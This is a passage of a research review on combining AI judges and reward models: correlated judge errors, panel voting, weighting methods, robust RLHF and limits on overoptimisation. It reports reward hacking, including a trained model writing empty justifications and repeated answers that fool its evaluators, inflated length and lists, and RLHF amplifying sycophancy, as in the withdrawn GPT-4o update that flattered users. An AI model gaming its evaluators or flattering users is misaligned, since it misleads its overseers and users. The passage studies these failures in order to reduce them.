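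Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding them. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges whose errors overlapped less with the others'. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on every dataset, and the variety measure rose by 25% to 56%. But the researchers used the same items to choose the best of several thousand candidate panels and to test it, so some of the gain is probably luck.

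### Better models share more wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, which had 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

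This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, so it differs from error correlation. It matters for votes with several options, where wrong votes do little harm if they are spread out but can win if they all go to the same option.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their errors about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Some of this could be due to mistakes in the reference labels, which look like shared errors. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when models rated job applicants' résumés, but they measured the models' errors against human ratings, which are also fallible.

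A judge that marks answers right when they match its own will credit a model for any mistakes the two share. If both are wrong on the same 15% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those, the model gets undeserved credit on 9% of all questions. The judge also marks down correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. In the data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

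### Fifteen models on Colombian law

This affects majority votes on questions that call for expert knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, and three other models also beat the majority. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

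Differences in quality among the models cannot explain most of the panel's shortfall. Their average accuracy was 75%, and the majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The panel did include some weak models, two with accuracies below 60%, and giving them equal votes might explain part of the shortfall.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover them. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence that the group knows the answers, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of questions. The benchmark is also small and has some defects. A few questions referred to a document that the models did not receive, and one answer option read "thirty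 percent (10%)". These defects would affect a single model and a panel alike, though they may inflate the agreement on wrong answers.

### The case for panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether a model's response contained it. Human annotators judged the same responses, and the researchers measured how well the judges agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, which, like weighted kappa, corrects for chance. In a fourth test, the judges ranked chatbots, and the researchers correlated each ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

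| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot ranking (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every test and cost seven to eight times less. It also beat its best member by small margins on three of the four tests, although Kohli describes the result as a comparison with the average judge. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink the question raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

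The task may explain much of the difference from Kohli's result. Checking whether a response contains a given answer requires little knowledge, so many mistakes are probably slips that another judge would not repeat. In Kohli's tests, the judge had to work out the answer, and an item that misled one judge often misled the others. The best judge varied from test to test, as in Kohli's data, and the panel did consistently well without anyone having to choose a judge.

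A mixed panel also reduces judges' bias towards models from their own family. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while people ranked it fourth. Verga and colleagues measured how much each judge's scores for different models differed from the human scores. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. Models from other families do not share a judge's preference for its own answers, so averaging their scores with that judge's can reduce the bias.

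### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If a panel has correlated errors, a better way of combining its votes might recover some of the lost accuracy. The standard method for raters of unequal quality comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It needs several raters' answers to many of the same items, but no reference labels. The algorithm works as follows:

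1. For each item, take the share of votes for each answer as the probability that the answer is correct.
2. Treating those probabilities as true, estimate how common each answer is, and how often each rater gives each answer when a particular one is correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer. A vote from a rater who seems accurate now counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

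The method treats raters who often agree with the others as accurate. This is reasonable if raters are independent given the correct answer, because then their only reason to agree is that they tend to be right. If they agree for another reason, the method fails.

Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions. Three are copies of one rater who is right 70% of the time, and the other two are independent and each right 80% of the time. The copies vote together, so they always form the majority.

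| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate after one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three copies | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Each independent rater | 80% | 71% | 62% |

Because the copies always agree, the algorithm treats them as perfectly accurate and counts every disagreement with them as a mistake by the independent raters. Its answers are right 70% of the time. If we counted the copies as one vote, the majority of the three distinct raters would be right 86% of the time.

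Real models are not exact copies, so the damage is usually smaller. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI, made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench, and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI. Kohli also used reference labels to weight each judge by its accuracy, which gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. The nine judges were fairly similar in accuracy, so their weights were probably close to equal.

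### Weights that allow for correlation

A more direct approach is to give less weight to raters whose errors overlap. Suppose three raters each have an error variance of 1. The errors of the first two correlate at 0.8, and the third rater's errors are independent of both. The average of the first two ratings has an error variance of (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9, only slightly lower than that of either rating alone. We then weight this average and the third rating in proportion to 1 divided by their error variances, which gives 0.53 and 0.47. The first two raters split the 0.53 equally, so the three weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47.

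The variance of the weighted average is 0.474, compared with 0.511 for equal weights. Even with a correlation as high as 0.8 and perfect knowledge of it, the weights reduce the variance by only 7%. For any number of raters, the general formula is

*weights = (inverse of the error covariance matrix) × (a column of ones), rescaled to sum to 1*

where the covariance matrix lists each rater's error variance and the covariance of each pair. If all raters are equally noisy and equally correlated, the formula gives equal weights, so it gains nothing, however high the correlation. It also leaves a bias that all the raters share untouched, because the weights add up to 1.

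The method needs reference labels to estimate the errors, and the number of correlations grows quickly with the number of judges, from 36 for nine judges to 496 for 32. Mistakes in the estimates can make the combined judgement less accurate, especially when they produce negative weights. Suppose two raters have error variances of 1 and 4, and the estimated correlation between their errors is 0.8. The best weights are then 1.33 and −0.33, because the noisier rater is useful mainly as a sign of which way the better one has erred. If the true correlation is 0.8, the combined judgement has an error variance of 0.8. If it is 0.5, the variance is 1.33, which is worse than using the better rater alone.

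Kohli tried weighting judges based on the correlations between their errors, estimating the weights on four fifths of the items and testing them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.4% on MNLI, from 77.7% to 78.4% on SNLI and from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench, but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. The gain on RewardBench was the largest from any correction in these tests and closed about a fifth of the gap to the independent panel, but the best single judge still did better, at 95.5%.

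Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones. This fits these panels well, but it is too strong as a mathematical claim, because the effective number describes an equally weighted average, and the example with three raters shows that other weights can do better.

### Asking what other people will say

If most raters make the same mistake, weighting them by how much they agree makes the problem worse. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* to find cases where a minority is right. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

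Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% answer yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know the right answer but know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that 24% will answer no. Since 40% actually do, "no" is more popular than expected, and the rule selects it.

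Suppose people understand that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% would if it were not. Anyone who is unsure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. If it is not the capital, the actual 60% falls below the average prediction, and if it is, the actual 90% exceeds it. The rule therefore gives the correct answer in both cases, even though a majority says yes in both.

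Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and estimates of artwork prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. Questions about state capitals suit the rule well, because the largest city is often a tempting wrong answer and many people who know the capital realise that others may make this mistake.

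The rule needs a second answer from every rater, but no reference labels. It also needs some raters who know the truth and can anticipate the common mistake. If all the raters accept an invented court case as real, nobody predicts disagreement and the rule leaves the error in place. The rule could not have corrected any of the 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's data, because an answer with all of the votes cannot be less popular than predicted.

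### Modelling what the judges have in common

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the quality of a response from the other things that judges reward. They assume that each score depends on the response's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. They also allow for direct links between some pairs of judges.

A weighted combination of judges' scores can remove the effect of a confounder only if the judges differ in how strongly they respond to it. Suppose one judge adds a point to long answers and another adds half a point. Doubling the second judge's score and subtracting the first's removes the effect of length and leaves the quality. If both judges add a full point, any weights that add up to 1 keep that point. Removing the effect can also add noise. If the judges have independent noise with a variance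 of 1, the combination that removes length has a noise variance of 5, compared with 0.5 for their plain average.

CARE estimates this structure from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges are taken into account. It splits this matrix into a part with few non-zero entries, which describes direct links between particular judges, and a part with a simple pattern, which describes hidden factors that affect many judges. For continuous scores, CARE extracts the factors from the second part, identifies which one is quality, and weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect it. For votes and preferences, it uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed, then estimates the factors from how the three groups' scores vary together.

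The scores alone do not show which factor is quality. By default, CARE chooses the factor behind the strongest shared variation, assuming that judges respond most to quality. If they respond more to length, the method will treat length as quality. A small set of human-rated examples can settle the choice if the human raters do not also favour length. The theory for continuous scores also assumes that the hidden factors are independent, but better answers are often longer. The theory still holds if a related assumption about how the factors affect the judges is slightly wrong, but not if quality and length are heavily confounded.

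Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 public benchmarks. The largest reduction in error they report, compared with existing ways of combining judges, is 26.8%. Even a reduction of that size would only lower a panel's error rate from 20% to 14.6%, which is useful but far from what independent judges would achieve.

Kohli doubts that such methods can overcome the limit, because errors correlate only slightly more within companies than between them. This argument is inconclusive because a confounder such as length can affect judges from different companies alike, and Kohli did not test CARE on the nine judges. Afrin and Shihab establish a firmer limit by proving that scores alone cannot reveal a fully shared error.

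### Treating bad labels as rare outliers

All of these corrections need several answers to the same item. When each pair of responses has only one label, the correction has to take place during training. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an adjustment for each label to the Bradley–Terry formula:

*log-odds of the recorded choice = score of chosen response − score of rejected response + adjustment*

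Training estimates the scores and the adjustments together. A penalty on the size of each adjustment keeps most at zero, so the method uses them only for labels that the scores cannot easily explain.

The adjustment limits how much a surprising label can change the scores. In ordinary training, a label's pull on the scores is 1 minus the probability the reward model gives it. If the model scores the rejected response 2 points above the chosen one, it gives the label a probability of 12%, so the pull is 0.88. The adjustment caps the pull at the penalty rate, which the developer chooses. With a rate of 0.6, this label's pull falls to 0.6, while labels with a probability of at least 40% keep their full pull.

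Bukharin and colleagues prove that the scores can be as accurate as they would be with clean data, provided that the share of bad labels shrinks as the dataset grows. If the share stays at 10%, the upper limit they prove on the error stops shrinking. The method needs no reference labels or repeated ratings, but it relies on bad labels being rare.

They tested it on two human preference datasets, HH-RLHF and a set of summaries of Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on preference labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the trained system's responses with those of the model before preference training. In dialogue, the robust version won 64.1% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 59.9%. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, gains of about 4 points are encouraging but not conclusive.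 Filtering out suspicious labels did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much computation. The evaluation also depends on one AI judge, which could be biased towards either version.

The method adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3's judgements matched these labels less often than they matched the rest. This suggests that many of the adjusted labels were mistakes, or at least that Claude 3's judgements and the reward scores both conflicted with the same raters' labels.

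The researchers tested the robust method on simulated robot-control tasks, where they knew the true reward and could add specific kinds of error to the labels. It did better than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. It also helped in a set of tests with a systematic error, in which the simulated raters gave too much weight to the end of each movement. On one task, it raised performance from 69% to 79% of what training on the true reward achieved. The method can therefore reduce the harm from a consistent bias, perhaps because this bias reversed only some of the labels.

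When most labels share the error, the same cap can increase the reward model's bias. Suppose pairs of responses differ only in padding, and 80% of labels favour the padded one. Ordinary training gives padding a bonus of 1.39 points, which reproduces the 80%. The careful raters' labels, which make up the other 20%, are now the surprising ones, so a cap of 0.6 weakens their influence and the bonus rises to 1.73 points. The reward model then predicts that 85% of raters will prefer the padded response, when only 80% do.

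## Training experiments: optimising against a combined score

A shared error that is too rare to affect an average can still determine what an AI system says, once developers use the score to choose or train its responses. Suppose one response in a hundred cites an invented court case, and every scorer on a panel overrates such responses by 3 points. In a random sample, the panel's scores are only 0.03 points too high on average. But best-of-K selection looks for high scores, and the extra 3 points may let one of these responses win whenever it turns up:

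| Responses drawn (K) | Chance of keeping an invented case | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.42 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.77 |

Adding scorers who make the same mistake would not change these figures. If one scorer in five made that mistake, the panel would overrate these responses by only 0.6 points, and better responses would usually score higher.

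RLHF has a similar effect, which grows with the training strength β. In the ideal case, if all responses would otherwise score the same, the share of invented cases rises from 1% to 17% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 2.

### A limit on the overstatement

In their August 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on how much selection can gain from scorers' errors. They model each judge's score for a response as

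*score = true quality + offset for the prompt + shared error + judge-specific error*

The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cannot change which response wins. A judge who is generous about all cookery questions has a positive offset on each of them. The two errors differ from response to response. For n equally noisy judges,

*variance of the panel's average error = shared variance + judge-specific variance / n*

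*expected disagreement = judge-specific variance × (n − 1) / n*

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average. The second formula assumes that the judges have the same offset. Shared variance appears only in the first formula, so a developer who chooses the panel with less disagreement can end up with the less accurate one. For example, a panel of five judges with a shared variance of 0.1 and a judge-specific variance of 2.5 has a disagreement of 2.0, and its average has an error variance of 0.6. Another panel of five, with a shared variance of 0.9 and a judge-specific variance of 0.1, has a disagreement of only 0.08, but its average has an error variance of 0.92.

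An analyst cannot identify the judges' shared error from their scores alone, and noise in an outside reference looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two references solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The analyst measures the judges' errors against each reference separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The references' mistakes cancel on average in this covariance. In a simulation where the panel's true error variance was 0.625, one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

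Finding two such references is harder outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

The limit on overstatement requires an assumption about extreme errors. The panel's average error must be zero on average over the responses the system might draw, and large errors must be no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. Leaving aside any offset, the expected overstatement of the selected response is then

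*expected overstatement ≤ √(2 v log K)*

where log is the natural logarithm. For equally noisy judges, v is the variance of an average with correlated errors, σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, which the selected response's error cannot exceed. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K responses. By the assumption about extreme errors, the expected value of that sum is at most K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the formula. The K errors do not have to be independent.

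For K = 16, judges with an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.4, the results are:

| Panel | v | Upper limit | Value if everything follows a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Five judges | 0.52 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited judges | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |

The last column adds the assumptions that the responses are independent draws and that their true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the errors. Under these assumptions, the actual overstatement is well below the limit, but the panels rank in the same order. Five correlated judges lower the limit by 28%, and an unlimited number of them by 37%. Five independent judges would lower it by 55%.

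The limit grows slowly with K, rising by only 41% when K goes from 16 responses to 256. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the selected response's true quality falls short of the best of the K responses by at most twice the limit.

In these results, the scores are exaggerated but quality does not collapse. In the bell-curve case, a single judge selecting from 16 responses (K = 16) still picks one that is on average 1.25 points better than a random response, and a larger K improves the pick further. Quality falls as selection gets stronger only if the very highest scores are especially unreliable, as with the invented court cases. In that example, the error variance is only 0.09, so the formula would limit the overstatement to 0.99 at K = 256, but the actual overstatement is 2.77. The formula fails because large errors are far more common than under a bell curve with that variance.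 Afrin and Shihab warn that measuring the variance does not show that the formula's assumption about large errors holds.

The limit applies to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. This condition can easily fail in training, because the system moves towards the kinds of response that its judges overrate.

### Testing the limit

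Afrin and Shihab first simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. Since they drew the errors from bell curves, the simulation checks the algebra and the code but does not show how real judges behave.

They then had five reward models from three families choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and the researchers marked them by exact matching against the known solutions. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of all 120 problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model, which the researchers had identified on other problems. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including the CARE method, reached between 9.2% and 10.8%,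 and none was detectably different from the plain average in this test.

The panel of five picked correct answers for 2.8 percentage points more problems than a typical single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated the answers it selected by less. It still failed to pick a correct answer for nearly three quarters of the problems that had one. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so better systems might give different results.

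In another test, four judges from three families had an effective number of about 1.5, lower than the effective number of about two for Kohli's panel of nine. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes count as errors the judges share, so the true effective number may be higher. They also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee based on measured errors. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was too weak to be useful in every one of the 855 cases they checked, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

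### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models trained on the same labels make mistakes that differ enough for averaging their scores to help, both in best-of-K selection and in RLHF.

The researchers trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in their pretraining seed, the random number that sets a model's starting parameters and determines which sample of text it learns from. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned every version into a reward model five times, using a different seed each time, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

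The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but differed much more in how they scored summaries that one of them had selected. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that choice 2.0 points above a random one, and models with other pretraining seeds scored it 1.7 points above. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from errors that models with other pretraining did not share. This comparison would not reveal errors that all 25 models shared.

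Eisenstein and colleagues next combined reward models in groups of five. A much larger T5 reward model compared each selected response with one from the system before selection. The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected response won, with K = 64 for summaries and K = 32 for dialogue:

| Task and size of reward model | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
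| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds in every row, as one would expect if models share errors that come from pretraining. The gains were modest compared with those from using a larger model. On summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, although on dialogue the five smaller models did slightly better. The plain average was usually as good as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average.

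Ensembles made more difference when the researchers used RLHF and allowed the system to drift far from its starting behaviour. These are the larger model's scores for dialogue when the smallest reward models guided the training:

| Penalty for drifting | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

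With a single reward model, weakening the penalty soon made the responses worse, although the training score kept rising. An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds allowed more optimisation, and the responses improved at first before they too began to get worse.

Even these results may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference labels and could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those labels, as a judge for the largest reward models. Its judgements confirmed that ensembles helped but showed more cases in which further training made responses worse.

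### Mistakes that every model made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes that training had produced under every reward model in an ensemble. They found five:

- In dialogue, the share of answers in the form of a list rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
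- News summaries became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers in the article.

These shared errors have different origins. Raters of the Reddit summaries slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. This fits the shared preferences that researchers have measured in other data. But about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers were lists, so raters showed no clear preference for them. The reward models seem to have generalised in the same wrong way from data that contained little evidence about lists. For news summaries, the reward models checked only whether the article supported the summary, and a short summary with no figures contains fewer claims that could be unsupported. Recruiting more varied raters might reduce the errors that come from raters' preferences, but it would not fix those in the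 news summaries, where the task itself rewards the wrong thing.

Eisenstein and colleagues favour the explanation that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can all be confidently wrong about responses unlike any in their training data. Training pushes the system towards such responses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes errors about one answer from errors about a form of answer, such as its length or use of lists. Tricks that exploit errors of form spread beyond the training set and can affect answers on any subject, whereas those that exploit an error about one answer do not spread.

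### Why an earlier experiment was more optimistic

Thomas Coste and co-authors had reached a more favourable conclusion shortly before, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They compared the plain average with two cautious rules, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. They drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With either cautious rule, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set never reduced quality. With the plain average, it reduced quality only when they had reversed a random 25% of the labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent a decline in quality.

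Combining scores cautiously can help when a response fools one scorer but not the others. For example, five scorers might all give one response 4 points but give another 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3 because it has fooled one of them. The second response has the higher average (4.2 against 4), but the first has the higher minimum (4 against 3). If a response fools all five scorers and gets 7 from each, neither taking the minimum nor penalising disagreement lowers its score, because the scores are identical.

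The two experiments differed in how much error the scorers could share. Coste and co-authors used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, both to produce the labels and to measure quality. A leaning in the labels could not count as an error, because the labeller also defined what was correct. Their ensembles had to cope with random label noise and with the quirks of individual models, which averaging and caution can reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for failures by hand, so they could find errors that the whole ensemble shared. Their result seems the better guide to practice. (Neither experiment covers deliberate tampering, where even a small share of corrupted labels can alter a trained model.)

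Later work has mostly tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that gives three scores. Under ordinary training, quality followed the usual pattern of rising and then falling. The single model with three scores closed much of the gap to a full ensemble. The paper used three scores because earlier work had found no gain from four or five models, as the formula for correlated errors would lead one to expect.

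Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with several specialised parts and then merged those parts into one ordinary model. Systems trained against the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than systems trained against ensembles of four, but their gold scores still declined after a peak. The reward models were also weak. On pairs that tested helpfulness, the ordinary unmerged model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 55.0% for an ensemble and 57.6% for the best merged version. Fu and Xue trained the gold scorer on the same preference data as the other models, so their test could not detect a bias in that data.

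### A crowd of evaluators that still collapsed

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on grade-school maths problems, whose answers anyone can check. They used a panel of evaluators from different companies. An evaluator read each solution and, without seeing the true answer, answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes".

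At first this worked well. When Qwen3-4B evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But when they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to answer yes.

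The next experiment averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The average reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

This result is more striking because the combined reward averages logarithms, which gives a doubtful evaluator a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the combined reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.29. One firmly sceptical evaluator could therefore have stopped the trick from raising the reward. But one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so the panel was not fully independent of the system. The experiment also covers only small models and one kind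 of problem.

Information from outside the panel did prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and showed it the true answer to some of the problems. When it saw the answers to 10% of them, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% accuracy fell only slightly. The logarithm may again be one reason for the large effect. An evaluator that can see the true answer might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, which is a reward of −9.2, so even occasional checks can heavily penalise a model that relies on empty arguments. This remedy requires questions with known answers, and the experiment does not show whether checks on maths would also prevent a collapse in open-ended writing.

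### How training amplifies a leaning towards agreement

A bias among raters can become much stronger in the system they help to train. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited labels and idealised RLHF, so their results do not depend on having too few raters.

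Let p be the share of the original system's responses that agree with the false belief. The rest correct it. The change in this share after training is

*change = p(1 − p) × (agreeing responses' average weight − correcting responses' average weight) / overall average weight*

where a response's weight is e^(β × score). Suppose 20% of responses agree at first, and each scores half a point more than a correcting response. The share rises to 29% at β = 1, 40% at β = 2 and 65% at β = 4. A system that is already confident of the facts is harder to sway. If only 1% of its responses agree at first, the share is still only 7% at β = 4.

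When optimisation is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. When optimisation is strong, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 4, for an average of 0.2. Training at an optimisation strength of β = 0.5 reduces sycophancy, but training at β = 1 increases it because it favours the rare high-scoring responses much more strongly. Best-of-K selection behaves in much the same way as K grows.

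Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create the difference, and its size depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If raters choose it 62% of the time, the reward model scores agreeing responses half a point higher, which is enough to raise the 20% in the example to 65%.

A reward model can favour correction on average even if raters usually favour agreement, because a few comparisons in which they firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. For example, raters might choose the agreeing response 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but the correcting one 95% of the time on the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then slightly negative.

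To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a hint at a wrong answer to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As K grew, best-of-K selection became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. In a separate comparison, a system was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

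This supports the explanation of how optimisation amplifies a difference in scores. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the difference, because the researchers did not measure the leanings of the people whose labels trained these reward models. They also instructed the language model to agree or to correct, and its responses may differ from those a system would give without such instructions. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so the effect on a whole system depends on which questions its users ask.

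Raters may favour responses that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If they share the belief, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that using separate labellers would reduce sycophancy, but they have not tested this. Separate labellers would not help with a misconception that most people share.

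Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the training that would stop sycophancy from increasing, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreement earns half a point, the penalty is half a point, and the share of agreeing responses stays at 20%. They did not test this, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-K selection. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement automatically. The detector will make mistakes too, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit them.

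## Deployed systems that run on pooled feedback

Operators of large AI products and websites pool far more votes than any experimenter can collect, so their records show how pooling performs when the number of raters is not a constraint.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

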